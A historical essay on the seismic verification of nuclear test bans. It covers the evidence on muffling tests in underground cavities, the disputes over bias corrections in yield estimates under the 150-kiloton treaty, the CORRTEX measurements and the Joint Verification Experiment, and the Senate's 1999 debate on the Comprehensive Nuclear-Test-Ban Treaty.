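The memorandum's factor of 300, however, compared a muffled explosion in a hypothetical cavity in one kind of rock with an ordinary explosion in another, the rock of the Nevada test site. After Cowboy, scientists expected an ordinary explosion in the cavity's kind of rock to produce waves about two and a half times weaker than one in Nevada. On that assumption, the cavity itself accounted for a factor of only about 120 (300 divided by 2.5), and the choice of rock for the rest. But Gnome, a three-kiloton test in the cavity's kind of rock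 in December 1961, produced considerably larger waves than Logan, a five-kiloton test in Nevada, so the expected advantage from the rock disappeared. Carl Romney of the Air Force still gave Congress a factor of 200 in March 1963, four months before the Limited Test Ban Treaty.

A nuclear test of the theory took much longer. In July 1959 the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission wanted one as soon as possible. A programme called Dribble was to include six explosions, but it ran short of money and stopped. When it resumed in 1962, its planners expected to need a year and $3.2 million to make a cavity for a 100-ton test. By 1965 they had spent more than that and had not begun construction. Richards and Zavales take this as a sign of how hard it was to make a cavity, even for people who did not need to hide the work. The delay was also partly due to poor funding, since the US government did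 not consider such experiments a priority.

In 1966 the Americans finally used a cavity left by a much larger nuclear explosion for a 0.38-kiloton test called Sterling. Calculations just before the test predicted that the cavity would reduce the seismic signal by a factor of about 125. The measured factor was 72, plus or minus 8, according to the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012). Sterling's signal was therefore about as strong as that of a five-ton explosion set off without a cavity. A later reanalysis found that Sterling had been almost fully decoupled and that a larger cavity would not have raised the factor much above 70.

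The figure of 70 applies only to low frequencies, meaning slow vibrations of the ground. At high frequencies Sterling's factor was below 20. The factor falls because a large ordinary explosion produces waves of roughly constant strength only up to a certain frequency, about two vibrations a second for ten kilotons, and above it they fade. A muffled explosion of the same yield produces much weaker waves, but they keep their strength up to about twelve vibrations a second, so the gap between the two explosions shrinks between those frequencies. The National Research Council gives a calculated factor of about 70 at low frequencies and about 15 at ten vibrations a second.

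For a long time, high-frequency signals were of little use for monitoring the Soviet Union, because they die out with distance and Western stations were far away. After the Cold War, seismologists gained access to data from stations in Russia, Central Asia, China and Mongolia. By 2000, Sykes therefore considered a muffling factor of 20 more realistic than 70.

Only one other muffled nuclear explosion provides much evidence. In 1976 the Soviet Union detonated 8 to 10 kilotons in a cavity left by a 64-kiloton explosion in 1971. The cavity was too small to muffle the bomb fully. The 1971 explosion had a magnitude of 6.06 and the 1976 explosion 4.06, so the seismic waves from the second were a hundred times weaker. The smaller yield accounts for a factor of 6 to 8, so the cavity weakened the waves by a factor of roughly 12 to 15.

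This result counts against Latter's argument that muffling falls off only gradually. Computer models that scientists had adjusted to match Sterling gave a muffling factor of 50 to 65 for the 1976 explosion, about four times too high. Stations as far away as Canada also recorded the test, and news reports at the time described it as a decoupled nuclear test.

Many Western experts had assumed that the Soviet Union knew far more than the United States about muffling nuclear tests in underground cavities and would use that knowledge to cheat. In the 1990s, Russian officials published a list of Soviet explosions, which included only one muffled nuclear test. Western experts had suspected that six small explosions at the same site were also muffled, but none was, and stations outside the Soviet Union had detected all six.

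### What each factor would hide

For each successive figure, the third column of the table gives the size of the muffled test that would look like an ordinary one-kiloton explosion. The last column does the same for a 0.1-kiloton explosion, roughly the smallest that the international monitoring network could detect across much of the world by the early 2000s.

| Decoupling factor | Origin of the figure | Looks like 1 kiloton | Looks like 0.1 kilotons |
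|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Teller and Latter to Congress, 1960 | 2,000 kilotons | 200 kilotons |
| 300 | RAND theory, 1959 | 300 kilotons | 30 kilotons |
| 200 | Romney to Congress, 1963 | 200 kilotons | 20 kilotons |
| 70 | Sterling, low frequencies | 70 kilotons | 7 kilotons |
| 20 | Sterling, high frequencies (upper limit) | 20 kilotons | 2 kilotons |
| 12 to 15 | Soviet test of 1976, partly decoupled | 12 to 15 kilotons | 1.2 to 1.5 kilotons |

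The fall from 300 to 70 reduces the yield that could be hidden by a factor of about four, and the improvement in detection from 1 to 0.1 kilotons reduces it by another factor of ten. Better monitoring therefore weakened the original claim more than the disappointing experiments did. Where rock transmits seismic waves poorly, however, the National Research Council puts the detection threshold at about 0.2 kilotons or more, and the yields in the last column rise in proportion.

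All these numbers are upper limits, because they assume that a factor measured at one yield applies at every other and that someone can build the cavity. Opponents of a total test ban told the US Senate in 1999 that a country could make a 70-kiloton test look like one kiloton, which would escape the monitoring network. The National Research Council called this "doubly false", because nobody can fully decouple a 70-kiloton test and the network would confidently detect a one-kiloton signal anyway. Sterling had shown a factor of 70 only at 0.38 kilotons.

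### The reviews and the reply

In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment still considered decoupling potentially the most effective way to evade a test ban, but not a credible one for tests above ten kilotons. A state could not secretly build a large and strong enough cavity, and even a fully muffled test of that size would have a good chance of being detected. Most experts thought that good stations inside the Soviet Union, backed by strict treaty rules, could monitor a limit of about five kilotons, though estimates ranged from one to ten. Below one or two kilotons, the office found no convincing evidence that seismologists could reliably identify muffled tests with the technology of the time, even if they could detect them.

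That view was more cautious than Sykes and Evernden's in 1982, when they were "certain" that a feasible network could soon detect one-kiloton tests.

The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) came closer to their position. The Academy's experts multiplied 0.1 kilotons by 70, as in the table, and got an upper limit of seven kilotons, but they rejected this limit as implausible because it was based only on seismic waves. A cheat would also have to excavate a cavity without anyone noticing, keep radioactive gas from leaking out, prevent everyone involved from talking, and predict the muffling from very few past experiments. Specialists were confident that they could solve particular problems in their own fields, but a secret test would require solving all of them together, and a weapons programme would often need several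 tests. The Academy concluded that nobody could reliably hide a decoupled test above one or two kilotons, and thought that only states with extensive knowledge of nuclear explosives could expect to overcome the difficulties.

Ten years later the National Research Council found little new information on decoupling, but better monitoring had made evasion harder. Its seismologists considered tests of one to ten kilotons, muffled by factors of 50 to 100, "not credible" for the countries of concern to the United States. Their analysis draws heavily on Sykes's papers, so it is not fully independent confirmation of his view.

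Leaking gas is a particular problem for muffled, or "decoupled", tests. An ordinary explosion melts the surrounding rock, which helps to seal in the debris. A decoupled explosion leaves the rock solid and pushes hot, high-pressure gas against the whole cavity wall, including any cracks in it. J. E. Carothers, who had headed the American panel that reviewed whether underground tests would leak, said at Princeton in 1992 that a cavity to fully decouple 20 kilotons in ordinary hard rock would be an unprecedented feat of engineering. He said he would not enter such a cavity even in a hard hat, and that his old panel would probably refuse to approve the test.

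William Leith of the US Geological Survey and Larry Turnbull, chief scientist of the US intelligence community's arms control staff, were among those who thought the reviewers were too dismissive. They pointed out that industry already makes very large underground spaces. Turnbull argued that the mining and petroleum literature shows such work is feasible and costs little compared with producing the nuclear material for a bomb. He also thought a tester could contain the debris, and he called decoupling credible for many countries. In 1993 Leith circulated a chart comparing large underground spaces around the world with the cavity that the Office of Technology Assessment had used as its example. The chart seemed to show that some existing mined caverns could fully decouple explosions of up to 15 kilotons.

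Sykes objected that the spaces in the chart were ranked by volume, with little regard for whether they could hold in the gas. When he took this into account, Leith's data gave a limit of about 1.5 kilotons, a tenth as much. Turnbull also listed two Soviet explosions in mines, in 1972 and 1979, as known cases of evasion, but neither was decoupled. The Soviet Union set off the 1972 explosion, of about two kilotons, to break up ore, and 47 stations recorded it. The 1979 explosion, of 0.3 kilotons, was meant to reduce methane in a Ukrainian coal mine.

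Turnbull's point about the 1979 explosion was stronger than his critics allowed. A Norwegian station recorded the explosion, but a recording does not by itself identify a nuclear test, and seismologists published their analysis of it only in 1993, a year after The New York Times had reported the explosion. Identification was also delayed at the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, where 340 underground tests took place between 1961 and 1989. Western seismologists documented most of them at the time, but they discovered another 26, mostly below one kiloton, only when archives from nearer stations became available after the Soviet Union broke up. These were small explosions that distant stations had missed, and none depended on a special cavity.

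The two camps were closer on the numbers than their language suggests. The National Research Council, citing a 2002 paper by Turnbull, reported general agreement among experts that decoupling is impractical above ten kilotons. The remaining disagreement was therefore about yields from one to ten kilotons. The reviewers arrived at their limit of one or two kilotons by judging several difficulties together, and the National Academy of Sciences acknowledged that experts had trouble agreeing on any single figure.

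Whether the remaining gap matters depends on what a state could learn from such small tests. Sykes noted that only about 5 per cent of American tests from 1980 to 1984 had yields below one kiloton, and that the most common yields were 7 to 20 kilotons. The National Academy of Sciences thought Russia and China could get useful results from small hidden tests, but that the tests would add little to the threat the two countries already posed. Less experienced states were less likely to keep a test secret, and small tests would not let them master weapons more advanced than those they could build without testing.

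### A real effect and a political campaign

James Killian, Eisenhower's first science adviser, wrote in his memoirs that Teller had wanted a dramatic demonstration that cheating was possible, and that decoupling was a "bizarre concept" that was "contrived as part of a campaign to oppose any test ban". Killian knew the people involved and was probably right about Teller's purpose. But Bethe, who did not want to defeat a ban, found the physics sound, and the Sterling test later confirmed it. Killian made a better criticism of his own side, which he thought should have made clear when "an apparent technical question is not really technical".

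Sykes considers the claim about 300 kilotons a major factor in the American decision to settle for a limited ban in 1963. Romney's testimony shows that the claim was still influential then, but there were other obstacles to a comprehensive ban, including the unexpected Love waves from Nevada and opposition in the Senate.

Teller and Latter were right that a cavity can greatly weaken the waves from a nuclear explosion, but their numbers were overstated even by what was known in 1960. The factor of 300 came from theory, the figure of 2,000 had even less support, and no one had shown that a cavity for hundreds of kilotons could be built. Soviet scientists correctly replied that the method was unproven in practice, although Sterling later proved it for a small explosion. According to the reviews of 2002 and 2012, muffling might still defeat seismic monitoring of tests below one or two kilotons.

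As of 2012, no one was known to have muffled a nuclear explosion of several kilotons in a cavity dug for the purpose, so the claim that a state could do so remained untested. Decoupling, as this muffling is called, came up again in 2026 in an American allegation against China.

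## The 150-kiloton limit and the charge of Soviet cheating, 1974 to 1990

While experts argued about small nuclear tests that a state might hide, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit tests too large to hide. On 3 July 1974, at a summit in Moscow, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons, more than ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Both men had hoped to agree on long-range missiles, but neither government was ready, and they wanted something else to show for the summit.

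The limit had little to do with what seismologists could measure. According to Gregory van der Vink and Christopher Paine's *The Politics of Verification* (1993), the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Before the Soviets could reply, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger raised the figure to 150 at the Defense Secretary's insistence. Stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of the three limits, but the highest interfered least with American weapons work. It also removed a possible Soviet advantage, because the Soviet Union could carry out very large tests on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya, while such tests in Nevada caused damage in Las Vegas.

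Van der Vink and Paine were parties to the dispute they describe. Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's 1988 study of seismic verification, so that study and their account are not independent. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that set up its own seismic stations in the Soviet Union and sued for the release of Soviet test data. Their figures are more reliable than their judgement of officials' motives.

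The limit took effect at the end of March 1976. Both sides could test large warheads until then, and each assumed the other had collected the data it needed for its next generation of missiles. The US Senate did not approve the treaty for another 14 years. President Carter withdrew it because he wanted a complete ban, and the Reagan administration, which opposed further limits, would not ratify it without better verification. Both countries nevertheless said they were observing the limit. They had agreed to tolerate one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, because weapon designers cannot predict a yield exactly.

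### From magnitude to yield

*Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties*, a 1988 conference paper, described detection and identification as "easy" at 150 kilotons, but yield estimation as "remarkably contentious". Seismologists first measure the size of the P-wave at many stations, correct each reading for distance and average the results into a magnitude. They then convert the magnitude into a yield with a formula fitted to explosions of known yield. The formula that the US government used was classified, but Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, gave one for large explosions in Nevada:

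- log Y = 1.25 M − 4.95

Here Y is the yield in kilotons and M is the magnitude. Nearly all the known yields came from Nevada, with a few from French tests in the Sahara. Both sites lie above unusually hot rock, which absorbs much of the energy of P-waves. The rock deep beneath the Soviet sites is colder, so explosions there produce higher magnitudes than Nevada explosions of the same yield. Analysts therefore have to subtract a "bias correction" from the Soviet magnitude before they use the formula.

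American seismologists had encountered the problem in 1965, when the United States set off an 80-kiloton test called Longshot on an Alaskan island. The Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons, nearly four times the actual figure. In Evernden and Marsh's version of the formula, an error of that size corresponds to a difference of about 0.46 in magnitude.

The largest Soviet tests in Kazakhstan under the treaty had a magnitude of about 6.2. The table shows how strongly their estimated yield depends on the correction.

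| Bias correction | Basis | Yield from the formula above |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nevada formula used as it stands | 630 kilotons |
| 0.2 | US government's choice in 1977 | 355 kilotons |
| 0.35 | Best fit for Novaya Zemlya | 230 kilotons |
| 0.45 | Best fit for Kazakhstan | 175 kilotons |

Jack Evernden and a colleague had demonstrated the bias in work for the Defense Department in the early 1970s, but the government did not accept their finding. When the treaty took effect, the Air Force began to report Soviet tests well above the limit. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific review panel unanimously agreed that a correction was necessary. But it recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested, to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test, and this made false alarms more likely.

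Critics of the treaty thought even this correction was too generous. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) called any such adjustment "at best an educated guess" and accused the Carter White House of cutting the estimates in half to avoid challenging Moscow. A correction of 0.2 does reduce the estimates by almost half, but the bias had a sound physical explanation, and seismologists could measure it in other ways.

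One way to estimate the correction used surface waves, which largely bypass the hot rock. Evernden and Marsh calculated the yields of 33 Soviet explosions from P-waves and again from surface waves. Without a correction, the P-wave yields were three to four times the surface-wave yields. A correction of 0.2 left a wide gap, while 0.35 closed it for Novaya Zemlya and 0.45 gave a better fit for Kazakhstan. Another method used travel times, because hot rock slows P-waves as well as weakening them. Arrival times that the Soviet Union had published for a station near its Kazakhstan site also gave a correction of 0.45. Some experts had suspected that strain released from the surrounding rock distorted the surface waves, but the travel-time method did not depend on surface waves.

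### What a factor of two means

Even with the right correction, repeated estimates of the same yield would scatter. As the term is usually defined today, the factor-of-two uncertainty of 1974 means that 95 per cent of estimates lie between half and twice the true yield. For a true yield of 150 kilotons, that range is 75 to 300 kilotons, and more than half of the estimates fall between 118 and 190.

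The Nixon and Ford administrations considered this adequate. They reasoned that repeated testing above the limit would be detected, and that a single undetected test would bring little military advantage. Reagan's officials disagreed. Robert Barker, the Pentagon official who led the American side in the testing talks, told two Senate committees in 1987 that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might have, "with 95 percent probability, an actual yield as high as 300 kilotons". He added that Soviet warheads had become smaller since 1974, so tests of 300 to 450 kilotons now mattered militarily.

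A 300-kiloton test had only about one chance in 40 of producing an estimate of 150 kilotons or less, though Barker's wording suggests that it would almost certainly have passed as legal. It had the same chance of producing an estimate above 600 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment put the chance of two such tests both producing estimates of 150 kilotons or less at about one in 1,600, and of three doing so at about one in 64,000.

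The office acknowledged that a cheating government would not need the estimate of its test to fall below 150 kilotons, since an estimate of 200 would prove little if the method could easily be wrong by 50. But the government could not control whether random error raised or lowered the estimate. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan suggested at a hearing that a 300-kiloton test might be estimated at 450, and Milo Nordyke, who directed verification work at the Livermore weapons laboratory, agreed that an evader would have to take this into account.

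A country could exploit a systematic error to cheat if it knew that the error made every test look smaller. But the known systematic error came from the small bias correction, which made Soviet tests look larger than they were. Officials were therefore wrong to assume that cheating was safe anywhere within the range of uncertainty.

The size of an uncertainty also depends on the confidence level at which it is stated. For a reading of 150 kilotons, a factor of 1.3 at 95 per cent confidence gives a range of 115 to 195. An uncertainty of a factor of two at 95 per cent confidence gives almost the same range, 118 to 191, when it is restated at 50 per cent confidence. Comparing two methods at different confidence levels could make one look far better than the other.

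Seismologists could reduce the random error by combining several kinds of waves. Besides P-waves and surface waves, they could use Lg waves, which the Earth's crust traps and guides over long distances. If each of n methods has an uncertainty factor K and their errors are independent, the combined factor is:

- F = K^(1/√n)

If each method alone has an uncertainty factor (K) of 2, combining two methods reduces the factor to 1.6, and combining three reduces it to 1.5. At 1.5, the chance that a 300-kiloton test would be measured at 150 kilotons or less falls below one in 2,000. This assumes that errors follow the normal curve even far from its centre, which the Office of Technology Assessment doubted. But combining measures did reduce uncertainty for explosions in Nevada, where researchers got a factor of 1.33 from three measures together, compared with 1.45 from the best single measure.

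To correct a bias, seismologists needed explosions of known yield at the Soviet site, because combining measurements would not remove it. The treaty provided for an exchange of such yields, but only after ratification, so by refusing to ratify it, the United States delayed the data it said it lacked. The Heritage Foundation replied that Moscow could supply false yields. This objection was reasonable, and many experts agreed that unchecked Soviet figures would be of doubtful value.

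### "Likely" violations

The Reagan administration repeatedly told Congress in the 1980s that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the 150-kiloton limit. In a 1984 paper, the Heritage Foundation reported the sceptics' view that the treaty was "basically unverifiable" and counted 15 tests since 1978 that appeared to be well over the limit. It conceded that nobody could prove a violation in a "purely scientific" manner, but thought it extremely unlikely that the Soviets had complied.

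The Heritage Foundation's best argument compared Soviet tests with each other, so it did not depend on the bias correction. Waves from two tests at the same site pass through the same rock, so analysts can compare the tests without knowing the true yield of either. Soviet tests in Kazakhstan after 1978 were about twice as powerful as those of the previous two years. If the earlier tests had been at the limit, the later ones must have been at about 300 kilotons. The later ones could be legal only if the Soviet Union had spent almost three years testing at less than half the permitted yield, which the foundation said "strains credulity".

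Evernden and Marsh's data confirm the increase. The highest magnitudes rose from 5.8 to 6.2, which by their formula means the largest yields roughly tripled. The argument still assumed that the Soviet Union had tested up to the limit from the beginning, which nobody had established. The largest tests in Kazakhstan had been similarly small in the two years before the treaty, when no limit applied. Some seismologists suggested that Moscow had later moved its larger tests from Novaya Zemlya to Kazakhstan.

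The Heritage Foundation also pointed to new Soviet missiles whose warheads it thought would have required large tests. But the treaty allowed such tests for almost two years before its limit took effect. Livermore's director told senators in 1987 that the laboratory normally assumed the Soviet Union had used that time for large tests, as the United States had.

Livermore itself had found no evidence of cheating, and its statistical studies of the test record indicated that the Soviet Union was observing a limit consistent with 150 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment reached the same conclusion in 1988. Of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974, about ten had central yield estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, about as many came out above the limit. If a country often tests close to the limit, some estimates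 will exceed it even when every test is legal, and all the Soviet estimates were within the scatter expected from legal tests.

Lynn Sykes and colleagues calculated that the six largest explosions in Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986 averaged 153 kilotons based on P-waves, or 150 when they included surface waves where available. In *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons* (1987), Sykes also argued that compliance had restrained Soviet warhead development.

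Even with a correction of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh found that the five largest Kazakhstan tests averaged about 175 kilotons. They suspected that the local rock or slight errors in the formula explained the excess, and they saw no technical advantage in testing at 175 kilotons instead of 150. Sykes got lower figures with a correction of only 0.35, so the choice of magnitudes and formula mattered too. The seismic evidence was strong against tests at twice the limit but could not rule out a few tests slightly above it.

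David Hafemeister, a physicist who was the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing in 1987, recalled in *Presidential Report to the Congress* (2005) that the government was divided over whether the Soviet Union had probably violated the treaty. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Defense Secretary's office thought it had, but the State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA did not. The agencies disagreed over the size of the bias correction, and Reagan broke the tie in favour of a "likely" violation. Hafemeister believed the process was politicised to relieve the pressure on Washington to follow Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, who had stopped testing in August 1985 and called for a complete ban.

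In June 1988 William Burns, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told a House committee that the evidence for a likely violation had grown stronger. Asked to explain, he said that the United States could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and added, "That is why we say that it is likely the Soviets are violating". Burns was treating doubt about a measurement as evidence of guilt, when it was a reason to suspend judgement.

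### A cable beside the bomb

The administration's answer was CORRTEX, a method of measuring yield at the test site. Technicians drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb's hole and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave from the explosion crushes the cable, and instruments at the surface record how fast it shortens. A larger explosion drives a faster shock wave, so the yield can be calculated from the speed. *Test ban compliance*, a news article in *Science*, reported that the recording unit was about the size of a suitcase.

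The case for the method was good because it did not depend on how rock thousands of kilometres away transmitted waves, and because American technicians would collect the data themselves and would not have to trust yields reported by the Soviets. In 1986 the administration predicted an uncertainty factor of 1.3 for explosions above 50 kilotons in types of rock already familiar from American tests. In public, officials often left out the condition about the rock.

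They also called CORRTEX a "direct" measurement, which was misleading. Like a seismometer, the cable measures how the explosion moves the rock, and analysts must infer the yield from that movement. For Piledriver, a 62-kiloton American test in granite, one stretch of the data gave estimates from 45 to 175 kilotons, with an average of 110. A narrower stretch, which analysts had learned to use from experience with earlier tests, gave an average of 60.

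The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that seismology could match the factor of 1.3 after calibration at the Soviet site. It suggested using CORRTEX for a few calibration tests, after which foreigners would not have to be stationed at every large explosion. Officials told a House committee that the study was "flawed" but gave no technical reasons. The committee asked for the reasons in writing and received none, and its chairman took the unusual step of publishing a rebuke with the transcript.

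CORRTEX also required advance notice of an explosion, so it could not detect secret tests or monitor a complete ban. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in 1988 that these limitations were "regarded as virtues by those in the US government who hope to slow" the move towards further restrictions. His statement supports van der Vink and Paine's charge that officials used the verification debate to delay a complete ban. It is stronger evidence than their inference because Gaffney had worked on the policy. It does not show that CORRTEX was a poor instrument, or that everyone who wanted it hoped to delay a ban.

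### American instruments in Kazakhstan

Private scientists got into the Soviet Union first. In May 1986 the physicist Thomas Cochran negotiated an agreement between the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences, as he recalled in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (1987). Under the agreement, American and Soviet scientists set up three temporary seismic stations around the Kazakhstan test site. In September 1987 they set off three large chemical explosions to test the stations and study how high-frequency waves travelled through the region.

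The US government was slower to set up seismic stations in the Soviet Union. In 1979 it proposed one in the city of Obninsk, and Moscow agreed, but the Americans withdrew the equipment after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In July 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 stations in the Soviet Union. The White House rejected the plan while Barker complained that seismologists had "no hard data" from Soviet territory. A consortium of American universities reached its own agreement with the Soviet Academy in April 1988, and within five years 11 stations were operating across the former Soviet Union.

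The two governments agreed in December 1987 to test their methods together in the Joint Verification Experiment. Each side would measure one nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Reagan said the purpose was "to facilitate an agreement on effective verification measures" (Reagan Library, 1988). The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second in Kazakhstan on 14 September.

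The Nevada result embarrassed the Americans. According to the Washington Post, two CORRTEX cables measured the test at about 155 and 163 kilotons, both above the treaty limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield. American officials insisted that the test was legal, and they were probably right. If the true yield was 140, the higher CORRTEX reading was 16 per cent too high, well within the margin of error claimed for the method, a factor of 1.3. But the same margin should have been allowed for seismic estimates of Soviet tests. One explosion could not show which method was more accurate in general, and the figure of 140 came from a government with an interest in the result.

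In 1989 the Soviet journal *Atomnaya Energiya* published the yields of many past explosions in Kazakhstan. A seismic station in Norway had recorded Lg waves from four of them, and the yields estimated from those waves were all within a factor of 1.3 of the published ones. This supported the Office of Technology Assessment's forecast, although there were only four explosions to compare and the published yields came from the Soviet Union itself. The explosions also predated the treaty, so the comparison tested the method but not Soviet compliance. The US government had six more yields, one from the joint experiment and five that the Soviet Union had supplied for past tests. It refused to publish them even though, according to van der Vink and Paine, the Soviet Union had given permission.

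### The vote of 1990

In February 1990 the Bush administration dropped the charge of "likely" violations and told Congress only that "past evidence suggested" that some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. On 25 September the Senate unanimously approved the treaty and its companion on peaceful nuclear explosions, both with new verification rules.

Hafemeister attributes the change to the CORRTEX measurements in Kazakhstan and to properly accounting for the difference in rock. A single well-measured explosion could have that effect because it helps determine the bias correction for the whole site, which seismologists can then use to recalculate the yields of earlier tests from old records. In his view, though, the experiment would have been unnecessary if the scientific process had been more open, since Evernden and Sykes had already argued for the higher correction it confirmed. In 1977,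 Evernden had presented evidence for a correction of at least 0.40, and that year's review panel knew that its own figure was too low.

The thaw in relations made the experiment possible. Moscow had rejected the American cable proposal in the early 1980s, but by 1988 it was also admitting American inspectors to its missile sites. A Soviet foreign ministry official told Paine that, after Gorbachev's halt in testing failed to win over Washington, Soviet negotiators mainly wanted to avoid offending the Americans while larger arms agreements were within reach. Participants remembered the personal contact best. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* quotes Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, as saying that the main result was the chance to talk with American nuclear physicists, not the monitoring procedures.

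The data settled most of the technical dispute, but the timing of Washington's acceptance depended largely on the thaw in US-Soviet relations. The claim that the treaty was "basically unverifiable" was overstated by the standard of adequacy that Nixon and Ford had applied, and so were the findings of "likely" violations. The sceptics were right that estimates from an uncalibrated site were uncertain and that someone should check Soviet yields independently. Their insistence on measurement at the test site also helped set a precedent for intrusive verification, which van der Vink and Paine welcomed.

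The argument about a complete test ban continued after the unanimous vote. The Senate's resolution supported both continued testing and negotiations to end it, while the Bush administration said any further limits would have to wait until the two governments had gained experience with the new rules.

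## The comprehensive test ban from the Senate vote of 1999 to the China allegation of 2026

In 1996, six years after the Senate's unanimous vote on the 150-kiloton limit, governments signed the complete ban that Eisenhower, Kennedy and Carter had failed to get. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear explosions of any size but does not define a nuclear explosion. Daryl Kimball explained in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that the five nuclear powers in the Non-Proliferation Treaty all take the ban to cover any test with a self-sustaining chain reaction, in which each atom that splits causes at least one more to split. They may still carry out "subcritical" experiments, in which the reaction dies out.

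The treaty also created a worldwide network of sensors, the International Monitoring System, and provided for on-site inspections. The network already operates, but no country can demand an inspection until the treaty enters into force, which requires ratification by 44 named countries. Nine of those ratifications are still missing, including those of the United States and China. The US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48 on 13 October 1999. Approval required a two-thirds majority.

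### What senators heard in October 1999

President Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in 1997, but the Republican leadership kept it off the floor until 30 September 1999, when the majority leader, Trent Lott, abruptly scheduled a vote. Sykes, who had helped negotiate the 1974 treaty and wanted the new one ratified, described how unevenly the two sides had prepared. Opponents in the Senate had spent months secretly compiling briefing books, and an aide to Senator Jesse Helms said he had worked on nothing else for two years. Most supporters began work a few days before the hearings. The only witness called specifically to testify about verification, the CIA's deputy director John Gordon, did so in closed session. Congress had abolished its Office of Technology Assessment, which had analysed many of the same questions in 1988.

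Three days after Lott's announcement, the Washington Post reported that the CIA could not monitor small Russian tests precisely enough to ensure compliance. Twice that September, analysts had been unable to tell whether activity at Russia's Arctic test site on Novaya Zemlya was a nuclear explosion. Spring (1999), writing for the Heritage Foundation in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, took this uncertainty as proof that nobody could verify the treaty. He also thought the monitoring network would do harm, because officials would treat a lack of evidence of a secret test as evidence that none had occurred. He added an objection about enforcement, that Russia or China could veto any United Nations Security Council action against a country caught testing.

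Lott told the Senate that muffling could make a 70-kiloton test look like a one-kiloton test, "which the CTBT monitoring system will not be able to detect". He took the factor of 70 from a speech by Larry Turnbull of the US intelligence community, but the only test to show that much muffling, Sterling, yielded 0.38 kilotons.

Lott was also wrong about the network, at least for the countries that worried him most. Its designers had aimed to detect any event of magnitude 4 or more worldwide. Sykes estimated that an unmuffled explosion in hard rock reaches that magnitude at 0.2 to 0.5 kilotons in much of Russia, North Korea and India. Where the ground transmits seismic waves poorly, it takes 0.8 kilotons to a few kilotons, so a network that only just met its goal might have missed a one-kiloton explosion there. But by 2000 the network could already detect events well below magnitude 4 across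 most of the northern hemisphere.

Helms claimed more broadly that every country of concern to the United States could muffle its tests, and that North Korea, China and Russia could all conduct "significant testing without detection". James Woolsey, a former CIA director whom Lott quoted, spoke mainly about the smallest tests, saying, "I do not believe that the zero level is verifiable."

Two days before Lott spoke, the American Geophysical Union and the Seismological Society of America had published a joint statement that had taken a year to prepare. They considered hidden tests credible "only for nations with extensive practical testing experience" and only up to a few kilotons. In their view, no country could rely on concealing a whole programme of tests, even small ones. They were confident that monitoring would meet the treaty's verification goals. According to Sykes, nobody in the Senate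 debate challenged what Lott and Helms had said.

The societies' statement contradicted Lott on the size of a test that could be hidden and Helms on who could hide one, but it did not contradict Woolsey, who was asking for something close to certainty. The American goal, as an official described it in 1999, was to identify secret explosions "of about a few kilotons", which is well above zero. Sykes likewise called Turnbull's claims false only for tests "of military significance", by which he meant a few kilotons and larger. The physicist Sidney Drell told senators that the United States would be able to monitor any testing "that might undercut our own security" in time to respond. Both Sykes and Drell were applying the old standard of adequate verification.

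On 23 September 1999, one of the suspicious dates, Norwegian instruments would have detected any event at the Russian site above magnitude 1.84, and they recorded nothing. Sykes calculated that any ordinary explosion there must have had a yield below about one ton of TNT, and that a fully muffled one was unlikely to have exceeded about 15 tons. He argued that Russia could learn nothing from such a test that it could not learn from a legal experiment. His calculation does not rule out an explosion below those limits.

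### An earthquake under the Kara Sea

Russia conducts subcritical experiments on Novaya Zemlya, as the United States does in Nevada. They take place underground and use much of the same equipment as the old nuclear tests, so satellite pictures cannot show whether the nuclear yield was zero or just small. In August 1997 this ambiguity and an error in locating an earthquake caused a diplomatic incident, which Sykes later reconstructed from news reports and public seismic data.

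On 14 August American intelligence noticed activity at the Russian site that resembled a nuclear test but was apparently a subcritical experiment. Two days later a small earthquake occurred under the Kara Sea, off Novaya Zemlya. The US government first located it with data from only two stations, both in southern Scandinavia, and someone entered the position of an old nuclear test as that of the new event. On 18 August the CIA issued a high-priority alert that Russia had probably conducted a nuclear test. The State Department summoned the Russian ambassador to hear a strong complaint, and the senior American diplomat in Moscow delivered another.

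Within hours, the monitoring system's data centre had placed the event well out to sea. Over the next few weeks, seismologists in the United States, Norway, France and Britain identified it as an earthquake. Yet two months after the event, Robert Bell of the National Security Council still called its origin ambiguous. In November the CIA conceded that the event had taken place under the Kara Sea, was not nuclear and was almost certainly unconnected to the test site. The agency would not say whether it was an earthquake or a non-nuclear explosion. Sykes pointed out, however, that a chemical explosion in the water would have left a clear mark in the seismic record, and there was none.

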